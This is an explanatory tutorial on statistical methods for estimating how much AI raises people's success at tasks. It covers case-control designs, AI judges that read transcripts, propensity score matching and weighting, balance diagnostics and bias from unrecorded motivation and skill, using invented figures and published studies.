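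Researchers can get more information from the same people by recording intermediate steps, which more people complete than finish the whole task. But progress on these steps may not lead to success at the end, as happened with the AI group's early lead in Active Site's DNA-assembly task.

### Starting from the successes

Epidemiologists often study rare diseases with a case-control design, which could also work for rare successes. The analyst collects the people who succeeded (the cases) and a sample of those who did not (the controls), then finds out how many in each group had used AI. This avoids having to follow a huge group and wait for successes.

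Suppose a million people attempt a task and 200,000 of them use AI. Of the users, 2 in 10,000 succeed, compared with 1 in 10,000 non-users, so there are 40 successes among users and 80 among non-users. The analyst takes all 120 cases and a random sample of 480 controls.

| Invented figures | Used AI | Did not use AI | Odds of having used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases (succeeded) | 40 | 80 | 0.50 |
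| Controls (did not succeed) | 96 | 384 | 0.25 |

Dividing 0.50 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of 2. This ratio is the same whether one compares the odds of AI use between cases and controls or the odds of success between users and non-users. When success is rare, the odds ratio almost equals users' chance of success divided by non-users' chance. The 95% interval from these 600 people runs from about 1.3 to 3.1, compared with 1.4 to 2.9 if the analyst had data on all million people, so the smaller set of records is nearly as informative about the ratio.

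With this design, the estimate still depends on what investigators detect. If half of the successful non-users go undetected, the cases will be 40 users and 40 non-users, and the odds ratio will double to 4. If investigators find all their cases through an AI company's monitoring, every case will be a user and the comparison will be meaningless. Investigators may also search harder for signs of AI use after a success than after a failure.

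Choosing controls is also difficult. They must come from the same population as the cases, so they should be people who tried and failed, and those people rarely come to anyone's attention. If the analyst in the example instead used the general public, half of whom use chatbots, the odds of AI use among controls would be 1. The odds ratio would then be 0.5, and AI would seem to halve the odds of success.

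An odds ratio alone does not give the absolute risk, which also requires the total number of people who made an attempt. The analyst also needs enough cases. With only five, two of whom had used AI, the odds ratio in the example would be about 2.7, but its confidence interval would run from roughly 0.4 to 16 however many controls the analyst added.

### Estimating the missing result from a transcript

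Non-users are hard to find and to compare with users, so some researchers have instead tried giving an AI model the record of what a user did with AI and asking it to judge how the same work would have gone without AI.

In February 2026, METR estimated how much time AI saved its own staff, using 5,305 transcripts that seven people had produced with Claude Code in January. One model summarised the transcripts. A second, GPT-5, identified the work that had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to do it without AI. METR estimated the time people had spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Dividing the estimated time without AI by the estimated time spent gave time savings of between about 1.5-fold and 13-fold, depending on the person.

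To check the judge, METR compared it with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own transcripts, and another estimated eight from the resulting code changes and task descriptions. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. METR considers the judge accurate enough to distinguish a 1-fold saving from a 10-fold or 100-fold one.

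But the human estimates were also guesses, because nobody had done the tasks without AI. Developers in METR's first trial had badly misjudged how AI affected their speed, so agreement with people's guesses is weak evidence of accuracy. METR lists a comparison with a randomised trial among its ideas for future work. Agreement between several AI judges doesn't show that their estimates are accurate either. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had three models estimate the unaided time for 7,524 changes to the code of OpenAI's Codex. The models almost agreed on which changes would take longest, but for the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

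METR believes its figures are too high and calls them a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive its staff became. The judge's time estimates were longer than people's for most of the 34 transcripts. It tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it sometimes missed work that the user undid or restarted in a later session. It also based its estimates on a general software engineer, although METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would have been faster. People use Claude Code mainly on tasks where they expect it to help, so the transcripts leave out much of the work on which AI would have saved little time.

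For hazardous tasks, the judge would have to estimate whether a particular person would have succeeded without the AI. That depends on the person's skill, persistence and access to other help, which a transcript shows only in part. A novice who asks basic questions might otherwise have found the answers in a textbook or given up, and the transcript may look the same in both cases.

### Tasks people would not have tried

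AI also changes which tasks people attempt. In METR's transcript study, one staff member judged in retrospect that 3.5 of eight code changes made with AI would not have happened without it. Those changes made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI, but that time was not saved, because the work would not otherwise have been done.

METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing code. Each document or code change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, so the engineer still writes four documents a day but makes eight code changes instead of four. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the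 square root of the number of documents times the number of changes, the gain is 41%.

The gaps between the three figures grow as AI improves. If code changes originally take five hours and AI cuts this to one, the uplift is 67% on the old work, 124% in value and 200% on the new work. A judge that reads transcripts estimates the uplift on the new work, which is the largest of the three. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for cases in which uplift on the new work greatly exceeds the gain in value, as when someone builds an elaborate tool only because AI has made it quick to build. The ordering depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and choosing their work accordingly, and it can reverse if they are wrong. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported gain was 3-fold in speed but only 1.4-fold to 2-fold in value,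 which fits the expected pattern.

When AI leads more people to attempt a hazardous task, the extra attempts are part of the harm. Suppose that 100 people would attempt a task without AI and 300 would attempt it with AI, and that 5% succeed in either case. The number of successes rises from 5 to 15, but a comparison limited to people who made an attempt would show no uplift because the success rate per attempt is the same. The 200 additional people would have had no chance of success without AI because they would not have tried.

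There are signs that AI encourages people to start. The "onboarding" uplift among RAND's novices may be one. In the NeuroGrid hacking contest reported by Help Net Security, 77% of registered AI teams attempted at least one challenge, compared with 72% of human-only teams, although the AI teams may have been more motivated already. To capture such an effect, an analyst has to include everyone who registered or enrolled, and count those who never made an attempt as not having succeeded.

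## How are AI users matched to similar non-users?

Matching estimates how AI users would have done without AI, based on the results of non-users who resembled them beforehand. The analyst pairs each user with one or more similar non-users, or weights the non-users so that, as a group, they have the same mix of recorded traits as the users. The remaining gap in success is the estimated effect of AI on the users.

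### An example with one covariate

Suppose 10,000 people try a hard exercise on a website for practising hacking legally. The site's records show whether each person was experienced or a beginner at the start, whether they used AI, and whether they solved the exercise.

| Invented figures | AI users | Users who succeeded | Non-users | Non-users who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced people (4,000) | 2,400 | 33% | 1,600 | 14% |
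| Beginners (6,000) | 1,600 | 12% | 4,400 | 4% |
| Everyone (10,000) | 4,000 | 24.6% | 6,000 | 6.7% |

Users are 3.7 times as likely to succeed as non-users, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. But 60% of the users are experienced, compared with 27% of the non-users, and experienced people do better with or without AI.

To correct for this, the analyst calculates the success rate non-users would have if 60% of them were experienced, which is 0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 4% = 10.0%. With this rate, the ratio falls from 3.7 to 2.46 and the gap falls to 14.6 points. The other 3.3 points of the original gap came from the users' greater experience. The 14.6 points are the effect of AI only if users and non-users with the same experience do not differ in something the site did not record, such as motivation.

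### The two assumptions in symbols

As before, A is 1 for users and 0 for non-users, and Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's results with and without AI. Let X stand for the person's covariates. The overlap assumption is

0 < P(A = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x that occurs.

In words, every kind of person has some chance of using AI and some chance of not using it. The assumption of no hidden confounding is

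{Y(1), Y(0)} ⊥ A | X,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and | X means "among people with the same covariates".

Weaker versions of these assumptions are enough to estimate AI's effect on its users. Every kind of user must have some chance of being a non-user, but it doesn't matter if some kinds of people never use AI. Among similar people, only Y(0), the outcome without AI, has to be independent of A, whether the person uses AI. People may therefore choose AI because they correctly expect to gain more from it than others would, as long as without it they would have done the same as similar non-users.

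These assumptions allow the analyst to replace an average that nobody can observe with one that the records contain:

Matching assumes that, without AI, users would have succeeded at the same average rate as non-users with the same characteristics x, so the non-users' observed success rate can stand in for the users' success rate without AI: E[Y(0) | A = 1, X = x] = E[Y(0) | A = 0, X = x] = E[Y | A = 0, X = x]. Here A is 1 for AI users and 0 for non-users, Y is 1 if the person succeeded at the task and 0 otherwise, Y(0) is the outcome the person would have had without AI, and X is the set of characteristics used for matching.

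The first step relies on no hidden confounding. The second holds because a non-user's recorded result, Y, is by definition the result without AI. Overlap ensures there are non-users with covariates x to average over. In the example, we use the 14% success rate of experienced non-users to estimate how experienced users would have done without AI, and the 4% rate of beginner non-users to estimate the same for beginner users. Averaging the two rates, weighted by the users' mix of experience, gives the 10.0%.

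### Choosing covariates

Real records may contain dozens of covariates. *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching* (King and Nielsen, 2019) considers it reasonable to include any trait known to affect the treatment or the outcome. On the hacking site, good candidates would be years of practice, programming work, weekly hours on the site, and success on similar exercises before the person had AI. Past success is especially useful because it partly reflects skill and persistence that no questionnaire recorded.

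Despite this advice, it is better not to match on a trait that affects whether people use AI but not how well they would do without it. One example is winning a free AI subscription in a prize draw. Matching on the prize would remove a source of variation in AI use that is unrelated to ability. The remaining variation would depend more on people's own choices, which could worsen any bias from hidden traits.

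The analyst should make matching decisions without looking at who succeeded. King and Nielsen show that an analyst who sees several estimates and reports the largest will overstate the effect on average, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own.

### Estimating the propensity score

With many covariates, exact matches are hard to find. Twenty yes-or-no covariates have more than a million possible combinations, so most of the 10,000 people on the site would have no exact match. The propensity score, e(X) = P(A = 1 | X), reduces all the covariates to one number, the probability that a person with those covariates uses AI. In the example, it is 2,400 / 4,000 = 0.60 for experienced people and 1,600 / 6,000 = 0.27 for beginners.

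With more covariates, analysts usually estimate the score by logistic regression, which assumes that

e(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₀ + α₁X₁ + … + αₖXₖ))).

The software chooses the coefficients α that best predict who used AI. Success plays no part in this calculation.

*Why Propensity Scores Should Be Used for Matching* (Jann, 2017) sets out the theorem behind the method, published by Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin in 1983. If there is no hidden confounding among people with the same covariates, there is also none among people with the same propensity score. For example, suppose 100 people have the same propensity score, a 40% chance of using AI. Fifty are experienced but distrust chatbots, and fifty are beginners who like them. On average, 20 people of each kind will use AI and 30 will not. Users and non-users will then both be half experienced and half beginners, even though the analyst matched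 them only on their scores.

The theorem covers only the traits used to compute the score. It also applies to the true score, but the analyst has only an estimate from a model that may be wrong. For example, if experience raises AI use among young people but lowers it among older ones, a model without an interaction term for age and experience will give many people the wrong score.

### Checking overlap

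Hashimoto and Yasunaga (2025), in *Propensity score analysis revisited*, place the overlap check right after calculating the propensity scores and before matching. The analyst plots the scores of users and non-users on the same axis and looks for regions that contain only one group. If every professional security tester on the site used AI, there would be no non-user to show how the testers would have done without it. The analyst would have to either leave them out, so that the estimate no longer covered all users, or use a model to guess their results without AI from those of less skilled people.

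Overlap can also be too small to be useful. If people of some kind have a 98% chance of using AI, there will be about 49 users for each non-user, and one non-user's result will be used to estimate how all 49 would have done without AI. In the programming course described earlier, where 950 of 1,000 students used AI, each of the other 50 would have to represent 19 users on average.

### Matching

Exact matching compares users only with non-users whose recorded covariates are identical. It needs no model of who uses AI, but many users may have no match. Coarsened exact matching reduces this problem by grouping values first, for example by treating everyone with two to five years of practice as alike. Each added covariate still multiplies the number of groups, and *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching* (2026) concludes that the method is no substitute for propensity scores when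 there are many covariates.

Propensity score matching pairs each user with the non-user whose score is closest. Analysts often set a caliper, the maximum distance allowed for a match. Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, cites research in which a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of the score's log odds, log(e / (1 − e)), removed more than 90% of the confounding bias from recorded traits.

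The estimate can depend on whether a non-user can be matched more than once. The hacking site has 2,400 experienced users but only 1,600 experienced non-users, so if each non-user can be matched only once, 800 experienced users will have no match. The remaining 3,200 pairs are half experienced and half beginners, and the estimated effect is 13.5 points instead of 14.6. This estimate is correct for the matched users, but they are no longer typical of all users. The analyst can keep every user in the estimate by reusing non-users or by comparing each user with the average of all similar non-users.

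### Weighting

Weighting uses the propensity score, e(X), without forming pairs. To estimate the effect on users, the analyst gives each user a weight of 1 and each non-user a weight of e(X) / (1 − e(X)). On the hacking site, an experienced non-user gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, and a beginner gets 0.267 / 0.733 = 0.36. The 1,600 experienced non-users then count as 2,400 people and the 4,400 beginners as 1,600, matching the numbers among the users. The non-users' weighted success rate is 10.0%.

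Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression* (Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta, 2023) measures this loss with the effective sample size, which is (Σw)² / Σw² when all weights w are positive. The 6,000 non-users in the example have an effective sample size of about 3,800, which is still large, but a few very large weights can reduce the effective size of a sample of thousands to a few dozen.

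Other weights estimate the effect on other groups. Weighting users by 1 / e(X) and non-users by 1 / (1 − e(X)) gives both groups the experience mix of all 10,000 people, so comparing them estimates the average effect on everyone. In the example, this is 12.4 points, which is lower than the effect on users because beginners, who gain less from AI, are more common in the whole population than among users.

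Ordinary regression also weights people, though less visibly. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta show that a linear regression of the outcome on treatment and covariates is equivalent to a weighted comparison, and that it can balance the groups around a population the analyst did not choose. In their simulated study of health insurance, the insured people had an average income of $27,200, but regression compared two weighted groups that each had an average of $28,500. Some people can receive negative weights, a sign that the regression is extrapolating beyond the data. On the hacking site, regression would estimate an effect of 13.0 points, which is the average effect for a population in which 45% of people are experienced.

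| Method (invented data) | Share experienced, users / non-users | Success with AI | Success without AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 60% / 27% | 24.6% | 6.7% | 17.9 points | 3.7 |
| Weighting to the users' mix | 60% / 60% | 24.6% | 10.0% | 14.6 points | 2.46 |
| One-to-one pairs, no reuse | 50% / 50% | 22.5% | 9.0% | 13.5 points | 2.50 |
| Linear regression | 45% / 45% | 21.5% | 8.5% | 13.0 points | 2.52 |
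| Weighting to everyone's mix | 40% / 40% | 20.4% | 8.0% | 12.4 points | 2.55 |

All four adjusted results use the same data and the same covariate. They differ only because AI helps experienced people more and each method averages over a different mix of people. Two studies of the same site could therefore report different uplift even if neither contains an error. The difference and the ratio again move in opposite directions down the adjusted rows.

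### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting depends on a good model of who uses AI. An analyst could instead model the outcome by using non-users' results to predict each person's chance of success without AI, written m(X). Subtracting the average prediction for users from their actual success rate gives another estimate of the effect on users, but this estimate is accurate only if the predictions are accurate.

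Doubly robust estimation combines the two models. It takes the average of Y − m(X) among users and subtracts the weighted average of Y − m(X) among non-users, with weights e(X) / (1 − e(X)). This weighted average measures the average prediction error for non-users with the same mix of traits as the users, so subtracting it corrects the users' average for that error.

Suppose the outcome model ignores experience and predicts a 6.7% chance of success for everyone. Users then appear to gain 24.6 − 6.7 = 17.9 points. But 10.0% of the correctly weighted non-users succeeded, so the predictions were 3.3 points too low. Subtracting 3.3 from 17.9 gives the correct 14.6. Now suppose the outcome model is right, but the propensity model wrongly gives everyone a 40% chance of using AI. The predictions average 10.0% for users and have no average error among either experienced or beginner non-users. The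 correction is therefore zero whatever the weights, and the estimate is again 14.6.

If both models ignore experience, the estimate returns to 17.9. A doubly robust method so gives the analyst two chances to adjust correctly for the recorded covariates. It can't adjust for a trait missing from the records, because neither model can include it.

### Checking balance

After matching or weighting, the analyst checks whether the covariates have become similar. The most common measure is the standardised mean difference. It divides the difference between the two groups' averages by a typical standard deviation, so that age in years and the number of exercises solved are on the same scale:

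d = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2).

Here x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the averages of a covariate among users and non-users, and s₁² and s₀² are its variances in the same two groups. For experience on the hacking site, d = (0.600 − 0.267) / √((0.240 + 0.196) / 2) = 0.71 before weighting. After weighting, d is 0.

Under the usual rule of thumb, as Wan describes it, a covariate is balanced if d is between −0.1 and 0.1. Some researchers accept values up to 0.25. *Double-adjustment in propensity score matching analysis* (2017) calls such thresholds arbitrary and notes that researchers don't agree on which one should decide whether a covariate needs further adjustment by regression.

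A difference that remains after matching biases the estimate more if the trait strongly predicts success. In the example, experience raises success without AI by 10 points, so an imbalance of 0.1 would bias the estimate by only about half a point. If experience raised success by 50 points, the same imbalance would cause a bias of more than 2 points. A fixed threshold would ignore this difference, so it is better to require closer balance on the best predictors of success than to apply one limit to every trait.

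A covariate can have equal averages in both groups and still be badly unbalanced. Suppose that users all have between four and six years of practice and average five, while half of the non-users have none and the other half have ten. The standardized mean difference, d, is 0, but no user has a similar amount of practice to any non-user. The variance ratio, which is the variance among users divided by the variance among non-users, would reveal the imbalance because it would be close to 0. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and researchers commonly accept values between 0.5 and 2.

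Balance plots help analysts check many covariates at once. One type has a row for each covariate, with one dot for its standardised difference before matching and one for the difference after. The second set of dots should cluster around zero. Another type shows the whole distribution of the propensity score or of a covariate in each group. Jann illustrates both with data on wages and union membership among 1,853 American women. Matching cut the standardised difference in time with an employer from 0.30 to 0.06, and brought its variance ratio from 1.27 to 1.06.

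Checks on one covariate at a time can still miss differences in how covariates combine. If the users are young experts and older beginners, while the non-users are older experts and young beginners, both age and experience may balance perfectly even though no user matches a non-user on both. Chen, Heng and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Biased Randomization Assumptions and Quantifying Imperfect Matching and Residual Confounding*, test for this by training a classifier on half of the matched pairs to identify the treated member from the covariates, then trying it on the other half. If it is right more often than chance would explain, some imbalance remains. They discuss a published study in which none of the usual tests found a significant difference in any covariate, but a similar classifier test found that the covariates could still predict treatment.

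### Why significance tests are poor balance checks

Many researchers check balance by testing whether each covariate differs significantly between the groups, and treat a non-significant result as reassuring. Imai, King and Stuart (2008) call this the "balance test fallacy" in *Misunderstandings about Causal Inference*. They used data on 428 students at a school with a dropout-prevention programme and 434 at a comparison school. The two groups differed in their earlier mathematics scores. The researchers then removed comparison students at random, which cannot improve balance on average. The average difference in scores stayed the same, but the t-statistic, which measures significance, fell from 3.7 to 1.6, below the conventional threshold of about 2. The difference became non-significant only because the smaller sample made it harder to detect.

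The same thing would happen on the hacking site. If the analyst kept only ten typical people from each group, the 33-point gap in experience would no longer be statistically significant, although d would still be 0.71. In the full data, a gap of 2.5 points would be significant even though d would be only about 0.05. Significance depends on both the number of people and the difference between the groups, but only the difference causes bias.

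Standardised differences do not systematically grow or shrink with sample size, but they vary more by chance in small samples. Wan makes this point by comparing a matched sample to a small randomised trial. With 50 people in each group, assignment by a fair coin toss would leave any given covariate outside the 0.1 limit about 60% of the time. A small matched study may therefore miss the limit on a few covariates even if matching has removed the systematic differences. A chance imbalance in an important trait can still push the estimate away from the truth, so it is worth adjusting for.

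### The dispute over propensity score matching

King and Nielsen recommend that researchers stop using propensity scores for matching, because people with the same score can be very different. Among the 100 people described earlier who all had a 40% chance of using AI, random pairing would match an experienced person with a beginner about half the time. Matching on the covariates themselves would avoid those pairs. The usual method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two people are on all covariates together, adjusting for the covariates' different scales and correlations.

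King and Nielsen also describe a "PSM paradox", in which making propensity score matching stricter worsens balance past a certain point. At first, dropping the pairs with the largest gaps in score removes people who are not comparable. Once the remaining pairs have close scores, though, the gaps are only weakly related to differences in the covariates, so dropping more pairs amounts to discarding people at random. For example, two groups that each contain one man and one woman are perfectly balanced on sex. If one person is dropped at random from each group, half of the time one group is left with a man and the other with a woman.

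"Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching" (King and Nielsen, 2019) argues that imbalance between the matched groups leads to bias because it makes the result depend more on the analyst's choice of statistical model. In one simulation, the true effect was 2, and King and Nielsen recorded the largest estimate from 512 regression models. With propensity score matching, the largest estimate moved further from 2 as they dropped more people.

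Wan replies that the mismatches within pairs are random. One pair may match an experienced user with a beginner non-user and another may do the reverse, so these differences offset each other and the groups become alike over many pairs. King and Nielsen's measure of imbalance doesn't reflect this because it averages distances, which are never negative and so can't cancel out. Wan also objects to their measure of bias, because picking the largest of hundreds of estimates would exaggerate the effect under any design. An analyst who has achieved balance with a reasonable caliper has no reason to keep tightening it.

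Jann accepts that random discarding does harm but attributes the harm to the matching algorithm. King and Nielsen's results seem to come from one-to-one matching without reuse, which throws away good matches. Comparing each user with all non-users whose scores are close avoids most of the random loss. Jann concedes that propensity score matching lets later modelling choices affect the result more, and that an analyst who wants results for a subgroup has to match again within it.

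Random mismatches cause no bias on average over many samples, as Wan says, but they may not cancel out in the one sample an analyst has. The choice of matching method can also change the estimate. In Jann's wage data, union members earned $1.43 an hour more than other women. Matching each member to similar non-members reduced the gap to $0.61 with the Mahalanobis distance and $0.39 with the propensity score. Using only the single nearest non-member by Mahalanobis distance gave $0.72. The 95% interval around the $0.61 estimate ran from $0.12 to $1.09, which was too wide to show which figure was closest to the truth. An analyst could therefore have chosen a reputable method to get a larger or smaller effect.

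The criticism applies most directly to simple one-to-one matching, the version researchers use most. Of 230 applied articles that King and Nielsen examined, 80% used it alone and another 14% used it after matching exactly on a few variables. Only 6% alternated between matching and checking balance. King and Nielsen say their results do not necessarily count against weighting or stratification, which divides people into bands with similar scores. For estimating uplift, a sensible compromise is to match exactly on the few traits that best predict success, such as experience, use weighting for the rest, and fix the method before looking at the outcomes. The paradox cannot arise on the hacking site because experience is the only covariate, so everyone with the same score has the same experience.

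### A matched study of AI-companion users

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used these methods to estimate how Replika, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, changed what its users wrote on Reddit. This outcome was harmless to study, but the data have the same structure as records of uplift because people decided for themselves whether to use the chatbot.

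Yuan and colleagues identified 3,451 users by searching for phrases such as "my Replika" and collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The three comparison groups were people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither. The last group had no starting dates, so the researchers assigned each member an artificial date, following the pattern of dates among the Replika users.

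The covariates were how often people posted, the 500 most common words in their posts, psychological features of their language, and earlier expressions of grief, loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts. The researchers used logistic regression to combine these into a propensity score, then divided the scores into 100 bands of equal width. They removed people with extreme scores and every band with fewer than five people from either group. Seventy bands remained, with 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

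Within each band, they compared the average outcomes of users and non-users, then averaged the differences, weighting each band by its number of Replika users. They call the result an average treatment effect, but this weighting makes it close to the average effect on users. The matched data left out more than 40% of the 3,451 users, so the estimate covers only those who had comparable non-users.

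Matching reduced the largest standardised difference between Replika users and non-users from 0.42 to 0.23. Yuan and colleagues judged this good because it was below 0.25, but the usual limit is 0.1. For a yes-or-no trait, a difference of 0.23 means that roughly 56% of one group has the trait, compared with 44% of the other. If the largest difference was in earlier loneliness, the Replika users would still have been noticeably lonelier than the non-users at the start.

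In the matched data, expressions of loneliness were 63% to 106% higher among Replika users, depending on the comparison group, and expressions of suicidal thoughts were 28% to 52% higher. A further analysis also found increases in both. It compared how each group had changed over time, which removes the influence of constant differences between the groups.

People may use Replika for months before they first post about it, so some of the traits measured before that post may already reflect its influence, and matching on them could hide part of the effect. The comparison groups consist of people who did not post about Replika, but some of them may have used it.

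Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that life events could explain some of the results. Of the 18 users of AI companions they interviewed, many had first tried one during a lonely period, and one interviewee had lost a partner. Someone who starts using Replika after such a loss, without having written about it on Reddit, would be matched to people whose posts looked similar but who hadn't lost anyone.

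## What goes wrong when motivation and skill are not recorded?

Matching makes users and non-users alike only in recorded traits. Motivation and skill often go unrecorded, and both can affect who uses AI and who succeeds. If users differ from their matched non-users in motivation or skill, the estimated effect of AI includes some of the effect of that difference.

### Where the bias comes from

The matched estimate is the users' success rate minus the success rate of the matched non-users:

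matched estimate = E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E*[Y(0) | A = 0].

The star marks an average over non-users after matching or weighting has given them the users' mix of recorded covariates. To get the true effect on users, we would need to subtract E[Y(0) | A = 1] instead, which is how often the users themselves would have succeeded without AI. Subtracting this term and adding it back gives

matched estimate = {E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 1]} + {E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E*[Y(0) | A = 0]}.

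The first bracket is the true effect on users. The second is the bias, which is the gap between how users and matched non-users would have done if neither group had used AI. The equation always holds because it is plain arithmetic. If there is no hidden confounding, the second bracket is zero.

If the only hidden confounder is a yes-or-no trait, the bias among people with the same recorded covariates is a product:

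bias = (share of users with the trait − share of non-users with it) × (how much the trait raises success without AI).

A trait biases the estimate only if it affects success and is not equally common among users and non-users.

### Motivation on the practice site

The hacking practice site in the matching example recorded people's experience but not their motivation. Suppose that, at each level of experience, 60% of users are highly motivated, compared with 20% of non-users. Without AI, beginners solve the exercise 2% of the time if their motivation is low and 12% if it is high. For experienced people, the figures are 10% and 30%. AI multiplies each of these chances by 1.5.

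These assumptions reproduce the site's records exactly. Experienced non-users succeed 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% of the time. Experienced users succeed 33% of the time with AI and would have succeeded 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22% of the time without it.

| Invented figures | Users with AI | Matched non-users | Users without AI (hidden) | Matched estimate | True effect | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
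| Beginners | 12% | 4% | 8% | 8 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Experienced people | 33% | 14% | 22% | 19 points | 11 points | 8 points |
| All users | 24.6% | 10.0% | 16.4% | 14.6 points | 8.2 points | 6.4 points |

The matched estimate of users' success rate without AI is 10.0%, but the true rate is 16.4%. As a result, the estimated effect of AI is 14.6 percentage points, when the true effect is 8.2 and the other 6.4 come from motivation. The 95% confidence interval around the estimate runs from about 13 to 16 points, so it excludes the true effect.

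If AI had no effect, users would still succeed 16.4% of the time and matched non-users 10.0%. AI would seem to multiply the chance of success by 1.64, even though the two groups had the same mix of experience.

Something similar happened in the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, report that among the 2,787 men in the placebo group, those who took at least 80% of their pills had a five-year survival rate 10.9 percentage points higher than those who took fewer. A 1980 analysis adjusted for many known risk factors, but a gap remained. The placebo is unlikely to have prevented deaths, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. Men who took their pills reliably may also have looked after their health better, and men who became seriously ill may have stopped taking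 the pills.

Other trials have found the same pattern. According to *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes*, women who took less than 80% of their placebo pills had hip fractures at twice the rate of women who took more. Another study found that people who reliably took their placebo had fewer car and workplace accidents, which suggests that general carefulness is part of the explanation.

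### When skill hides a real effect

An unrecorded trait can also make AI look less helpful than it is. Suppose skilled people see little need for AI, so only 20% of users are skilled, compared with 60% of non-users. Without AI, skilled people succeed 12% of the time and others 2%. AI again multiplies each group's chance of success by 1.5.

Users would then succeed 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4% of the time without AI, and they succeed 6% of the time with it. Non-users succeed 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 2% = 8% of the time. AI has raised the users' success rate by half, but it looks harmful in the records because users succeed less often than non-users. A developer who treated that difference as the effect of AI might decide that the model needed no further safeguards.

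The direction of the bias is predictable in simple cases. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (Ding, VanderWeele and Robins, 2017) includes a rule for a hidden trait that makes people more likely both to get the treatment and to do well without it. Such a trait can only bias the estimate upwards or leave it unchanged. The rule extends to several hidden traits if they are independent and all work in this direction. It does not cover cases where motivation pushes the estimate up and skill pushes it down. The two biases might cancel, but we could not tell from the records whether they had.

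People's expectations of AI can also bias the estimate downwards. When people choose AI because they hope to gain from it, their choice biases the estimate unless they would do as well without AI as similar non-users do. When the outcome is simply success or failure, only people who would otherwise fail can gain. If people can judge even roughly whether they would fail without AI, users will tend to have poorer prospects without it than similar non-users.

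The developers who held back tasks from METR's trial seem to have made this kind of judgement. Suppose that, in ordinary work, such a developer uses AI for tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but take 2 hours with AI, and does 2-hour tasks by hand. The recorded times would then average 2 hours both with and without AI, even though AI cut the time for the longer tasks tenfold.

### Skill can also change the size of the effect

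AI may help skilled people more or less than it helps unskilled people, but this is a separate issue from confounding. Suppose a prize draw decides who gets AI, and AI raises the success rate by 10 points for skilled people and 2 points for everyone else. The comparison between users and non-users is unbiased because the draw makes skill equally common in both groups on average. Now suppose AI adds 5 points for everyone, but skilled people are more likely to choose it. The comparison is then biased unless the analyst can adjust for skill.

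If skill is not recorded and it affects both who uses AI and who succeeds, the estimated average effect will be wrong. The estimate is still a correct average for the people studied if skill only changes how much AI helps.

On the practice site, motivation plays both roles. Beginners who use AI gain 4 percentage points on average, but the highly motivated ones gain 6 (from 12% to 18%) and the rest gain 1 (from 2% to 3%). Someone determined to cause harm is probably more like the highly motivated beginners, so even a correct average for all beginners would understate AI's effect on the people who matter most for safety.

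Hidden confounding can also create a false difference between groups. In the site's records, beginners who use AI succeed 3 times as often as matched non-users, while the ratio is 2.4 for experienced people. AI seems to help beginners more in relative terms, but the true ratio is 1.5 for both groups. The recorded ratios differ because high motivation multiplies a beginner's chance of success by six but an experienced person's by only three. An analyst looking for extra uplift among beginners could easily mistake this difference for an effect of AI.

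### Why balance checks cannot reveal the problem

A balance check compares recorded covariates, and matching can do very well on it. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, gives an example from the records of 9,104 people who had left hospitals in Ontario after a heart attack. About a third left with a prescription for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Before matching, the largest standardised difference among 24 covariates was 0.91, for a history of high blood fats. After matching, none was above 0.03.

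The 24 covariates included age, smoking, other illnesses and laboratory results, but not how carefully each patient followed medical advice. The placebo studies suggest that this could matter for survival, and we can't learn anything about it from the figure of 0.03.

Austin notes that randomisation balances unmeasured traits as well as measured ones, on average. Chance imbalances shrink as a trial grows. With 10,000 people in each group, the standardised difference in a typical continuous trait will usually be within about 0.03 of zero. On the practice site, the standardised difference in motivation is 0.89, and recruiting more people of the same kind would not change it.

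Different unrecorded facts can produce identical records, so a better analysis of the same records cannot solve the problem. Each row below exactly matches the site's success rates and mix of experience.

| Highly motivated (users / non-users) | Users' success without AI | True effect of AI | Matched estimate | Imbalance in experience after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common in both groups | 10.0% | 14.6 points | 14.6 points | 0 |
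| 60% / 20% | 16.4% | 8.2 points | 14.6 points | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 24.6% | 0 points | 14.6 points | 0 |

In the last row, high motivation raises unaided success from 3% to 13% among beginners and from about 12% to 35% among experienced people. To choose between the rows, the analyst needs information from outside the records about how much users and non-users differ in motivation and how much motivation affects success.

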